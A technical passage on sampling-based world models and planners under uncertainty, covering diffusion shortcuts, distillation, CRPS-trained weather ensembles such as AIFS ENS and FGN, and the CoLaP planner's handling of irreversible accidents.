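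A robot has much less time. The planner used with LeWorldModel compares 300 action sequences in each round of its search, and a deterministic model needs one call per sequence for each predicted step. A diffusion model that takes four denoising steps and samples ten futures per sequence needs 40 times as many calls. In DIAMOND, denoising took 12.7 of the 20.4 milliseconds needed for each imagined frame, even with a small network and only three denoising steps.

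Sampling doesn't prevent drift over long rollouts either, since small errors can accumulate even when each frame is sharp. DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model stayed stable for hundreds of frames but was more likely to drift in parts of the map that players seldom visit. It also had a short memory, so when a player walked up to a wall and lost sight of the surroundings, the model sometimes generated a different area or gave the player a new weapon.

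Dreamer 4 reduces drift in two ways. Its network predicts the clean latent state instead of the velocity. The velocity includes the random noise x₀, so a network that predicts it must output fine, irregular detail. Hafner and colleagues suggest that small mistakes in this detail accumulate over a rollout. Dreamer 4 also adds slight noise to the past frames when generating a new one, so that the model relies less on details that may be wrong.

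### Larger steps without the average

Taking fewer steps is the obvious way to save time, but a large step moves the sample towards an average of futures. Frans and colleagues solve this with shortcut models, which receive the intended step size d as an extra input. For the smallest steps, they train as ordinary flow-matching models. For a step twice as large, the target is where two smaller steps would lead:

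v(x, τ, 2d) = ½v(x, τ, d) + ½v(x′, τ + d, d), with x′ = x + d·v(x, τ, d).

This loss is also a squared error, but each starting draw has only one target, so there are no conflicting targets to average. In the cyclist example, small steps from a starting draw of 6 m always lead to the right-hand side, and a network that learns to cover the distance in one step is trained to reach that same endpoint. In ordinary training, the same draw is paired sometimes with a cyclist on the left and sometimes with one on the right. Some risk remains for draws near zero, as with a Gaussian latent variable.

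Frans and colleagues start from 128 small steps, so doubling the step size seven times leads to a single step. This adds about 16% to the training compute.

Dreamer 4 combines shortcut training with the clean-state prediction described above. Hafner and colleagues measured the effect of each change on 20-second Minecraft videos. They used the Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos. A lower distance means the two are more alike.

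| Version | Frames per second | Fréchet video distance |
|---|---|---|
| 64 ordinary steps | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 ordinary steps | 9.1 | 875 |
| 4 shortcut steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| 4 shortcut steps, clean-state prediction and new loss weights | 9.1 | 102 |
| Complete model | 21.4 | 57 |

Shortcut training recovered nearly all the quality lost by using only four steps. The new loss weights reduce the importance of very noisy examples because, as Hafner and colleagues note, the best prediction for such examples is close to the dataset average and teaches the network little. Porcher and colleagues did the opposite for FlowWM, possibly because it generates twelve frames of large feature vectors at once, so more of the selection between futures happens at high noise levels.

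The complete Dreamer 4 model runs in real time on one GPU. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Oasis tended to add large structures after a player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

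Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent inside the model, using 2,541 hours of recorded play and no practice in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long games and found a diamond in 0.7%, which no agent had done before under these conditions. Training in the model worked better than copying the recorded players, especially for the harder items. The researchers did not try a deterministic world model, so we can't tell how much the agent gained from sampled futures.

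### Fast models that drop rare outcomes

Another way to save steps is distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate a slow "teacher". A popular version, distribution matching distillation, minimises the reverse KL divergence,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ_y student(y) log[student(y)/teacher(y)].

This penalises averaging heavily. If the student ever puts the cyclist in the branch, where the teacher never puts her, the divergence is infinite. In practice, the method adds noise to both models' samples, which keeps it finite. But the sum covers only outcomes that the student produces. If the student never sends the cyclist left, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, when the teacher sends her left half the time, but only 0.01 nats when the teacher does so 1% of the time. The student can therefore leave out a rare accident and barely increase the divergence.

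Experiments on image and video generators support this. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that distillation to a few steps generally makes models cover less of the range of possible images. In a controlled comparison, a version of distribution matching called DMD2 lost variety as training went on, while MeanFlow kept it. MeanFlow learns the average velocity over a whole step. Work described in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) places it in the same family as shortcut models. According to *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026), the loss of variety is considerably worse for video than for images.

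Much of the diversity seems to be lost early in sampling, when the noise is high and the sample could still become any of several outcomes. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) corrects this by changing only the first step. *1.x-Distill* (2026) attributes the loss to guidance, a common technique that makes samples match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. If the teacher uses strong guidance at high noise levels, the student learns to produce only the most common outcomes, so the method turns guidance off at those levels.

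Other researchers have changed the training objective. *sDMD* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that measures how far the student's samples would have to move to match the target distribution as a whole. With two to four steps, its image and video models produced more varied samples than DMD2. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) trains the student to reproduce all the clean outcomes that could have produced a noisy sample, instead of only their average. Transition matching, also covered in the survey of flow and diffusion models, makes each step a random draw whose mean is the usual flow-matching step. It gave better images with 16 to 32 steps than flow matching did with 128 to 256.

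Most of this evidence comes from text-to-image and text-to-video models, where losing an outcome reduces variety. In a world model, the same loss can remove an accident from the predictions the planner uses. The Fréchet video distance would barely change, because it pools videos from many situations. To check for the loss, a developer can run the slow and fast versions many times from the same situation and count the outcomes that matter to the planner. If the slow version predicts a fall in 1% of samples, 1,000 samples from the fast version should contain about ten falls. If they contain none, the fast version has almost certainly lost the outcome or made it much rarer.

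## Samplers trained with probabilistic scores, and ensembles of models

A diffusion model needs several network calls to produce one sample, but a network that takes random noise as an extra input, as latent-variable models do, can produce one in a single call. Training such a network with squared error would teach it to ignore the noise, because the conditional mean is the best prediction whatever the noise is. The developer instead runs the network at least twice on the same situation, with fresh noise each time, and scores the outputs together.

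### CRPS and the energy score

The usual choice is the CRPS. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the model and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

A lower CRPS is better. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. On its own, it would train the network to output the median every time. The second term is half the average distance between two draws, and subtracting it rewards variety. With both terms, the expected score is lowest when the draws follow the same distribution as the real outcomes. For a model that always gives the same output, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

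For the cyclist at even odds, the average scores are as follows:

| Model's draws | First term | Second term | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 every time, or +2 every time | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 2 | 2.33 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| −2 or +2 with equal probability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The score also trains the model to get the probabilities right. If the cyclist goes right with probability q and the model samples that outcome with probability p, the average CRPS is 4(p − q)² + 4q(1 − q). Only p depends on the model, so the average is lowest at p = q.

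CRPS applies to one number at a time. For a state with several numbers, a developer can add up their separate scores, but the total ignores how the numbers depend on each other. The energy score has the same form but uses the distance between whole vectors:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

For example, when the agent enters the prize location in Go-Right, both prize lights come on a third of the time and both stay off the rest of the time. A model that samples each light separately still gives each one the right probability, so its summed CRPS is 0.44, the same as that of a model that samples them jointly. The joint model, whose lights agree, gets a better (lower) energy score, 0.31 compared with 0.37 for the separate one.

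### Training with only two draws

In training, the averages have to come from a few draws. With M draws x₁ to x_M, the obvious estimate of the CRPS is

(1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|.

The double sum includes M comparisons of a draw with itself, which are always zero, so the estimate understates the variety. The fair CRPS corrects this by dividing by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M².

The correction matters most when M is small. Suppose the cyclist goes right 70% of the time. With two draws and no correction, the expected score is lowest for a model that predicts she goes right 90% of the time, but the correction moves that minimum to 70%.

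The fair CRPS for two draws is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. A network can't exploit this by placing one draw far to the left and the other far to the right, because each draw uses its own noise and the network can't coordinate them. If it placed the cyclist at −100 m or +100 m at random, both draws would land on the same side half the time and miss her by about 100 m, for an average score of 50.

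The fair CRPS also has a weakness: if one of two draws matches the outcome exactly, the other can be anywhere without changing the score. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) note that the low-precision arithmetic common in training can make this more likely. They therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, which blends 95% fair CRPS with 5% uncorrected CRPS. With two draws, this moves the best-scoring probability for the cyclist only from 70% to 70.5%.

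### Errors that the score barely penalises

As with a Gaussian latent variable, a few draws may still put the cyclist in the branch. CRPS does little to remove them. If a share w of the draws lands at 0 and the rest are split equally between the two sides, the average score is 1 + w². With 10% of the draws in the branch, the score is 1.01, compared with 1 when none are there.

Rare outcomes have the same problem. If the cyclist goes left 1% of the time, a model that never sends her left scores 0.0400, and a correct model scores 0.0396. In a noisy training run, this small difference may have little effect. CRPS is therefore good at getting a model to produce separate futures instead of their average, but it does not ensure that every draw is possible or that the model includes a rare accident. A developer can check both by drawing many samples from one situation and counting the outcomes,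 as with distilled diffusion models.

### Two operational models at one weather centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two weather models trained with different losses. AIFS Single, operational since February 2025, minimises squared error and produces one forecast. AIFS ENS is trained on CRPS, using two draws at a time, and produces 51 forecasts. ECMWF (2025) announced the operational launch of AIFS ENS on 1 July of that year, and both models were upgraded to version 2 on 12 May 2026. They have similar architectures and both use a grid of roughly 30 km, so they offer an unusually close comparison of the two losses. However, the AIFS ENS members also start from slightly different estimates of the present weather, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment.

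The clearest difference is in fine detail. Lang, Alexe and colleagues compared wind maps one day and ten days ahead. By day ten, the squared-error model had lost small-scale detail, whereas the CRPS model's members showed no visible blurring. According to the forecasters' guide, ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, AIFS ENS also identifies extremes better than AIFS Single. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that the 2026 upgrade partly reduced the smoothing in AIFS Single's forecasts, but that this greater realism did not directly improve its scores.

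ECMWF's published skill figures mostly compare AIFS ENS with its physics-based ensemble. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports improvements of up to 25% for conditions above the surface over a year of forecasts. AIFS ENS did worse high in the atmosphere, and its forecasts of wind speed 10 m above the ground were less accurate when checked against weather stations. Its spread was somewhat too large for many variables, probably because it uses starting perturbations designed for the physics-based ensemble, which makes larger errors. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early warning of a possible extreme event but predicted too little rain. AIFS ENS underestimated the rain more, probably partly because its grid is coarser.

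We can't tell from these figures how much of the skill comes from CRPS. Comparing the squared error of one AIFS ENS member with that of AIFS Single would not answer the question either, because a single draw from even a perfect sampler has twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean. In the cyclist example, the expected squared error is 8 for a draw and 4 for the mean. The fair comparison is between AIFS Single and the average of many AIFS ENS members.

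Training on CRPS takes more compute than training on squared error. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report that AIFS Single, a squared-error model, takes about three days to train. They consider such models attractive for trying out new features because they need less compute to train. AIFS ENS, the CRPS model, took about seven days on 128 GPUs. Both models take about four seconds on one GPU to compute each six-hour step of a single forecast. AIFS ENS needs more compute to run because it makes 51 forecasts, which can run in parallel. ECMWF estimates that it still uses only about a thousandth as much energy as the physics-based system.

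### ECMWF's comparison with diffusion

ECMWF's first machine-learned ensemble used diffusion. ECMWF's *Enter the ensembles* reports that the ensemble's members showed more small-scale detail than the squared-error model's forecasts, despite a coarser grid. *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS*, by Alexe, Lang and colleagues, compares this version with a CRPS version at a resolution of about one degree, or 111 km. The diffusion model takes 20 denoising steps to advance the weather by 12 hours, while the CRPS model advances it by six hours in one call. A 15-day forecast therefore takes 600 denoising steps with the diffusion model and 60 calls with the CRPS model.

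Both versions produced well-calibrated forecasts with realistic detail. They required about the same amount of compute to train, since diffusion needs more training steps but CRPS needs several forecasts at each step. Lang and Magnusson later reported that the CRPS version was more accurate in tests. It can also be trained on long rollouts, and ECMWF chose it for operational use.

Lang and Magnusson say CRPS models could take orders of magnitude less compute to run than diffusion models. The gap was smaller in ECMWF's own timings. At one-degree resolution, a 15-day forecast took about 2.5 minutes with diffusion and about one minute with CRPS, although the CRPS time includes reading and writing the data.

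A robot's planner may benefit more, because a single-call sampler can generate the same number of futures with a quarter of the network calls that a diffusion model with four denoising steps needs.

### Too much detail instead of too little

Models trained on CRPS can produce spurious small-scale variation, the opposite fault to blur. In early versions of ECMWF's model, this variation spread to larger scales as the forecast went on. Lang, Alexe and colleagues reduced it by smoothing the present weather to a grid of about 2.5 degrees before adding the predicted change.

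The score does not penalize this fault because it is computed separately at each location. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) demonstrates this with sine waves. Suppose the real outcome is a wave whose peaks may fall anywhere, and a model draws waves of the same height but the wrong wavelength, also with peaks anywhere. At every point, the model's values have the right distribution, so its CRPS is as good as that of a model with the right wavelength.

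Their remedy is to split each map into a smooth part and the remaining detail, then apply the almost fair CRPS to each. Forecast skill stayed the same, and the amount of small-scale variation moved closer to that of real weather. AIFS ENS has used this multi-scale loss since the 2026 upgrade and no longer needs the smoothing step.

The energy score can compare whole maps, which could make it a simpler solution. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) tested this by training one-degree models with three losses: CRPS, an energy score over the whole map, and an energy score over small neighbourhoods combined with a little of the whole-map score. Skill was broadly similar, but in the tropics the neighbourhood score did best and the whole-map score did somewhat worse than the others.

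They then trained smaller models with twelve different losses. CRPS at a single scale and the whole-map energy score both controlled fine detail poorly. The energy score can detect wrong patterns in principle, but with tens of thousands of grid points it is not very sensitive to them. Every loss that treated scales separately improved the detail, and the weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of score. These models were small and trained briefly, so larger models may depend less on the loss.

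### FGN and its 32 random numbers

FGN (functional generative network), a weather model from Google DeepMind, also trains on fair CRPS with two draws. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe how it predicts the weather six hours ahead:

1. The network receives the weather now and six hours ago.
2. It also receives 32 random numbers.
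3. These numbers adjust the normalisation layers throughout the network, which rescale its internal signals. The adjustment follows the same learned rule everywhere on the globe.
4. A single pass through the network gives the next state.

Drawing new numbers therefore has the same effect as slightly changing the network. AIFS ENS adds noise in a similar way but draws separate values for each point of its internal grid.

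FGN's loss scores each variable at each location separately, so it doesn't directly reward realistic patterns. A separate model for every location could minimise the same loss and produce maps in which neighbouring towns have unrelated weather. FGN still predicts realistic patterns. Alet and colleagues suggest this is because all the randomness in about 87 million outputs comes from the same 32 numbers, and the network processes every location with shared weights. The easiest way to get every location right may be to learn how the locations vary together.

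They present this as speculation, and sharing noise does not guarantee the right joint distribution. Suppose a single random number controls both prize lights in Go-Right. A network could switch the first light on when the number is in its top third and the second when it is in its bottom third. Each light would have the right probability, but the two would never come on together. In a weather model, shared weights make this less likely because similar places respond to the noise in similar ways. A world model that predicts one latent vector may have no such structure, so the energy score is a safer choice there. The next section covers a planner that adds an energy-score sampler to LeWorldModel.

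### FGN's margin over GenCast

Alet and colleagues compared FGN with GenCast on the weather of 2023, using 56 forecasts from each. FGN had a better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, by 6.5% on average. Its CRPS was also better on quantities that depend on several outputs at once, by 8.7% for averages over regions between 120 and 3,828 km across and by 4.8% for wind speed, which combines two predicted components. FGN's forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, partly because its shorter time steps suit the software that tracks the storms.

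The loss and the noise design explain only part of FGN's margin over GenCast. FGN also combines four separately trained networks, each about three times the size of GenCast's, and its training includes rollouts of up to eight steps. With one network of GenCast's size, 12-hour steps and no rollouts in training, FGN matched or beat GenCast on 91% of the combinations and was 2.7% better on average. Adding rollouts raised the average improvement to 4%. The full version still produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute on one Google AI chip, eight times faster than GenCast.

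Some of FGN's maps, especially of humidity high in the atmosphere, show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers constrain the output slightly too much and that a few more might help. They also replaced one of the networks they had trained after detecting unstable rollouts from its power spectra. About 0.1% of forecasts had broken down by day 15 in the version trained without rollouts, but they found no such cases after training with rollouts.

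### What disagreement between networks measures

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks separately and see how much their predictions differ. This method doesn't reveal the fork if the networks minimise squared error, because they all have the same target, the conditional mean. With enough data, they all predict that the cyclist will be near 0.

Suppose each network learns from its own n recorded swerves and predicts their average. The networks' predictions then have a standard deviation of 2/√n metres. This is 1 m after four swerves, 0.1 m after 400 and 0.02 m after 10,000, while the real positions keep a standard deviation of 2 m. The disagreement between networks measures only epistemic uncertainty and gives almost no sign that the cyclist may swerve to either side. As an ensemble forecast, these networks would have a CRPS close to 2, no better than a single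 network.

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the 2018 method of Chua and colleagues, deals with the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each of its networks outputs a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ² instead of a single point. The variance of the combined forecast is

average of σₖ² + variance of μₖ.

The first part estimates the randomness in the world, and the second estimates the disagreement between networks. To evaluate a plan, PETS simulates many copies of the agent's state, draws each copy's next state from one of the networks' Gaussians, and averages the resulting rewards.

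With plenty of data, each PETS network would predict a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 m for the cyclist. That spread is correct, but a bell curve is the wrong shape, since it would put 38% of the draws within 1 m of the middle of the lane. Adding more such networks would not help, because they would all learn the same curve. To represent the fork, each network has to be able to produce separate outcomes. Each of FGN's four networks can do this because it is a sampler, and FGN uses the differences between the networks only to cover epistemic uncertainty.

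Disagreement between networks is still useful for deciding when not to trust a model, as Tian and colleagues showed by penalizing plans on which the networks' predictions differed. But a planner that measures risk only by disagreement would confidently overtake the cyclist, because the networks all predict that the left side is clear.

Weather forecasting offers an apparent counterexample. Subich and colleagues describe an ensemble that Mahesh and colleagues built in 2024 from 29 separately trained networks. It was well calibrated, even though each member's forecasts were as smooth as squared-error forecasts usually are. But the members also started from slightly different estimates of the present weather, and those differences grew, adding variety that separate training alone would not have supplied. Lang, Alexe and colleagues note that ensembles of squared-error models tend to have too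 little spread.

The same approach would work for the cyclist only if the model received some input that determined her choice, such as her lean, and the developer varied it within the camera's margin of error. Without such an input, every perturbed forecast still ends near the branch. Calibration also doesn't make the individual members realistic. An ensemble can have the right spread on average even if every member makes a storm too weak, and a planner that calculates damage from each member separately could then underestimate it.

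## Choosing actions over several sampled futures

A model that samples separate futures helps only if the planner scores each future before it averages. Averaging the cyclist's sampled positions instead would put her back at 0 m, where overtaking on the left looks free. For K sampled futures z⁽¹⁾ to z⁽ᴷ⁾ of a plan, the planner should therefore minimise

V = (1/K) Σₖ J(z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where J is the cost of one future. In Huang's robot test, this choice alone separated a planner that almost never hit the obstacle from one that hit it more than half the time. But the average is only as good as J, and a cost that worked with a single predicted future may not suit several.

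### Thin ice and a locked door

Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner, CoLaP (Contingent Latent Planning), around this average. It runs on top of LeWorldModel and counts time in steps of five actions each. In their thin-ice example, an episode lasts 50 steps, and the direct route to the goal takes 10 if the ice holds. Half the time the ice breaks, and the agent is stuck until the episode ends. The direct route therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour around the ice takes 20. LeWorldModel's own planner crosses the ice because it predicts a single future, in which the agent doesn't fall through.

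Chowdhury and colleagues prove that more search can't correct this. They compare two environments with the same mean prediction. In the safe one, stepping onto the ice always leads to a state between "across" and "fallen", and the agent reaches the goal from there. In the dangerous one, the agent either crosses or falls. A planner given only the mean receives the same inputs in both environments, so it takes the same route. With the numbers above, crossing is 10 steps faster than the detour in the safe environment and 10 steps slower in the dangerous one, so either route loses 10 steps in one of them.

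A second example shows why a plan may need to depend on what the agent sees. Two doors lead to the goal, each in 10 steps, and one of them, chosen at random, is locked. An agent that tries the locked door needs 8 more steps to reach the goal through the other, so guessing takes 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, so checking it first takes 12. A fixed sequence of actions can't respond to what the switch shows, so a planner that compares only fixed sequences counts the visit as 2 extra steps with no benefit.

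### How CoLaP scores a plan

Chowdhury and colleagues leave LeWorldModel unchanged and add a small network that takes its prediction and some random numbers as input. The network outputs an offset, and the prediction plus the offset is one sample of the next latent state. LeWorldModel then predicts the following step from that sample. They train the network with the energy score on 5,000 episodes that were not used to train LeWorldModel, because LeWorldModel's errors are smaller on its own training data and a sampler trained on them would learn too narrow a spread. Moments just before a possible accident are rare, so the researchers make them half of the training examples, regardless of what happened next. They found these moments from positions logged by the simulator, and a developer with only video would need another way to find them. Apart from the random numbers, the network's only input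 is LeWorldModel's prediction, so it gives the same spread to any two situations with the same predicted mean.

The samples were checked with a simple classifier trained to tell fallen agents from safe ones in the latent space. Near the ice, the samples included both outcomes in 31% of situations, which the single prediction could never do. Even when the agent actually fell, the classifier labelled the single prediction safe.

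The cost also had to change, because the latent distance to the goal can be smaller for a fallen agent near the goal than for a safe one on the detour. CoLaP uses a learned time-to-goal, d(z, z′), which estimates the fewest steps from z to z′. Training pushes d up between random pairs of recorded frames, but holds it at 1 or less between consecutive frames. Because d obeys the triangle inequality, it can't exceed the length of any chain of recorded steps from z to z′. The recordings contain steps into the hole but none out of it, so no chain limits d from the hole to the goal, and training pushes it up to a cap of about 50 steps. The function thus learns that a fall is irreversible without any labels, but it would give a harmless state the same high value if the recordings happened to contain no way out of it.

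For this to work, d must be able to differ between the two directions. If it were symmetric, one step into the hole would imply one step out, and

d(fallen, goal) ≤ d(fallen, ice) + d(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + d(ice, goal).

A fall would then cost at most one extra step.

To handle cases like the locked door, each candidate has a main plan and an alternative ending. After one or two steps, the planner sorts the sampled futures into two groups by the similarity of their latent states and gives each group the ending with the lower total time. The grouping prevents the planner from using information that the agent will not have. If the planner could pick an ending for each future separately, it would value the trip at 10 steps, as if the agent always picked the open door, and skip the switch. The alternative ending is included so that the planner values a visit to the switch correctly. The agent never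 follows it directly, because it executes only the first two steps of the main plan before planning again.

### What the parts contributed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested all combinations on four navigation and reaching tasks with irreversible accidents. When the hazards are switched off, a planner that predicts only one future solves at least 99.5% of these problems, so the failures come from the hazards.

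| Cost and type of plan | One predicted future | Eight sampled futures |
|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Latent distance, with branching | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| Time-to-goal | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Time-to-goal, with branching | 70.1% | 91.4% |

Without branching, sampling added 6.5 points with the latent distance and 21 points with the time-to-goal. The samples include the fall, but the planner avoids it only if its objective penalizes a fall heavily enough. With a symmetric time-to-goal, the same eight futures gave 61.1%, no better than with the latent distance.

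CoLaP takes longer to plan than the planner with one predicted future, so the researchers equalized planning times by giving the single-future planner 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans. On three of these tasks and one in which a pusher can fall into a pit, the single-future planner's average success rate rose from 59.6% to 61.8%, compared with 81.4% for CoLaP.

Branching added little in the table because the ice breaks without warning, so the agent observes nothing useful beforehand. On the locked-door task, CoLaP succeeded in 71.0% of episodes, compared with 59.0% for the sampler without branching. With the true simulator and true times in place of the learned model and cost, branching raised success from 59.0% to 87.0%. The agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes with branching and never visited it without branching. Errors in the learned model therefore probably reduce the benefit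 of branching.

Over nine tasks, CoLaP averaged 66.8% and LeWorldModel's published planner averaged 45.4%. The closest competitor, the sampler without branching, averaged 60.0%, but CoLaP's real lead over it may be smaller than 6.8 points. This is because the sampler's listed scores on the four hazard tasks match the appendix's results for 32 futures, and it did better with eight futures.

Policies trained directly on the recordings did best on all three manipulation tasks, ahead of CoLaP. When a block could fall into a pit, CoLaP succeeded in 13.5% of episodes, LeWorldModel's planner in 37.5% and the best policy in 42.0%. When a cube could slip into a hole, CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% and the best policy in 32.5%. Most of the difficulty in these two tasks remained with the hazards switched off, when a planner using one predicted future and the time-to-goal solved 19.5% of the block problems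 and none of the cube problems. LeWorldModel's latent state barely changes when the cube moves, and the safe route around the pit is usually too long for a planner that looks five steps ahead. In the third task, where the pusher could fall, CoLaP recovered all of the 14.5 percentage points lost to the hazard, but its 50.5% success rate was still below the best policy's 65.5%.

### How many futures to draw

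The chance that K independent samples all miss an event of probability p is (1 − p)ᴷ. Eight samples miss a 50% event 0.4% of the time and a 1% event 92% of the time. A planner needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1% event at least once.

Across CoLaP's four tasks, success peaked with eight futures and was 90.4% with 16 and 87.9% with 32. *EpicWorldModel* found little difference between two, five and ten futures in a maze. These results apply when the bad outcome is common, as in CoLaP, where a typical crossing of a hazard fails half the time. They don't justify relying on eight samples when the danger is a rare accident. A model with explicit probabilities, such as a mixture or a set of discrete codes, is more efficient for rare accidents, because the planner can evaluate an outcome with a 1% probability once and multiply its cost by 0.01.

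Drawing more samples also does not correct a wrong model. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. In a task where a robot pushes blocks, the study varied the share of training clips that showed an action other than the robot's default. When that share was 5%, averaging 16 rollouts per action instead of using one lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12. When it was 0.5%, regret stayed above 0.68, because extra rollouts reduce the noise in an estimate but not its bias. The paper's planner therefore doubles the rollouts only for actions whose scores are too close to separate, and only if the training data cover those actions. Otherwise it requests new data.

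Some models are biased towards showing success. *MiraBench* (2026) altered prompts for robot video models so that the task should fail, and counted how often the generated video showed success anyway. The rates were 60.0%, 37.9% and 0.0% for three models, with about 30 clips each. If a model generates successful outcomes whatever the action, averaging over a hundred of its videos will not reveal that an action would fail.

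### Shared noise across candidate plans

A planner that compares hundreds of plans tends to pick those with lucky samples. Suppose 100 candidate plans cross the ice, and the planner draws eight futures for each. If the agent falls in f of them, the plan's average time is 10 + 5f steps, which beats the detour if f is 0 or 1. This happens for 3.5% of crossing plans. With 100 such plans, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks better than the detour, and the planner then chooses to cross.

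The remedy is to use the same random numbers for every candidate. Nearly identical crossing plans then fall in the same samples, so they look good or bad together, and the chance of a mistake stays near 3.5%. Chowdhury and colleagues share the noise among all candidates in a round of the search and draw new noise for the next round. Sharing doesn't help with rare accidents, because every plan looks safe if none of the eight draws contains the accident.

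### Expected cost or the worst cases

A cautious developer may want the planner to give bad outcomes extra weight. A standard way to do this is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes. If the ice breaks with probability p, crossing takes 10 + 40p steps on average, so a planner that minimises expected time takes the detour once p exceeds 25%. The average over the worst quarter of outcomes is 10 + 160p steps (for p up to 25%), so a planner that minimises this CVaR takes the detour once p exceeds 6.25%. A planner that considers only the worst sampled future takes the detour whenever at least one sample contains a fall.

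Scoring actions by their worst sampled futures has not improved success in the tests so far. Across the nine tasks, scoring by the worst quarter gave a success rate of 58.1%, against 60.0% for the plain average. In tests by Kim and colleagues, scoring each action by its worst rollout gave slightly higher regret than their standard planner whenever at least 5% of the training clips departed from the default action (0.28 against 0.26 at 5%).

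CVaR can partly make up for a cost that understates disasters. With the true simulator, Chowdhury and colleagues also scored futures by their summed distances to the goal. A branching planner that averaged this cost fell through the ice in 17% of episodes, and CVaR reduced that to 4%. But CVaR also lowered success on the locked-door task from 87.5% to 55.0%. With the expected time as the cost, plain averaging succeeded in 100% of episodes on the ice and 87.0% at the doors. It is therefore better to correct the cost first, and to use CVaR if the developer is willing to give up average performance for safety or doubts the model's probabilities. CVaR also needs more samples, since the worst quarter of eight futures is only two futures.

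### Planning on good luck

A planner that averages futures ignores chance, but a planner can also make the opposite error and treat chance as something the agent can choose. Suppose the car's planner samples combinations of its own action and the cyclist's swerve, then picks the one with the lowest penalty. That combination is "overtake on the left while she goes right", with a penalty of 0, so the car overtakes on the left. But the car can't control which way she swerves, and the expected penalty for overtaking on the left is 50.

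This can happen in any method that generates actions and outcomes together and then selects for success. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions. The first earns 10 or −10 and the second earns 6 or 4, each with equal probability, so their expected rewards are 0 and 5. The Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards as one sequence, searches for the sequence with the highest return, so it chooses the first action. The Decision Transformer learns which actions preceded which returns, and the user then gives it a high target return. If the target is 10, it also chooses the first action, because only that action ever earned 10.

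Diffusion planners can make the same mistake. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes them as sampling a trajectory τ from

p(τ | success) ∝ p(τ) p(success | τ).

The probability of a trajectory, p(τ), is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices, π(aₜ | sₜ), and of the environment's responses, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Selecting successful trajectories changes both sets of probabilities, but the agent can change only its choices. The confusion in AvoidFuzzyBear was similar, except that the recorded agent had seen the bear, while here nobody knows the outcome in advance.

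*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always earns 1 and another earns 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded players chose between the two at random, a third of the episodes that earned 1 contain the gamble. A model that imitates those episodes will gamble a third of the time, however much data it has, and will average −0.17 instead of the 1 that the safe action guarantees. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that asking a model for a high return yields the best policy only under strict conditions, including a nearly deterministic environment. Many standard benchmarks are nearly deterministic, which hides the problem.

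Some diffusion planners generate only the states and use a second network to infer the actions that connect them. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) found that this works better on complex robot tasks. Generating only the states doesn't remove the optimism, because the plan would still include the cyclist moving right, which no action of the car can bring about. Replanning helps when the agent can recover, but not once it has fallen through the ice. *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (2023) added randomness to simulated walking tasks. Every method it tested did much worse, but one that replanned when its plan became unlikely held up comparatively well.

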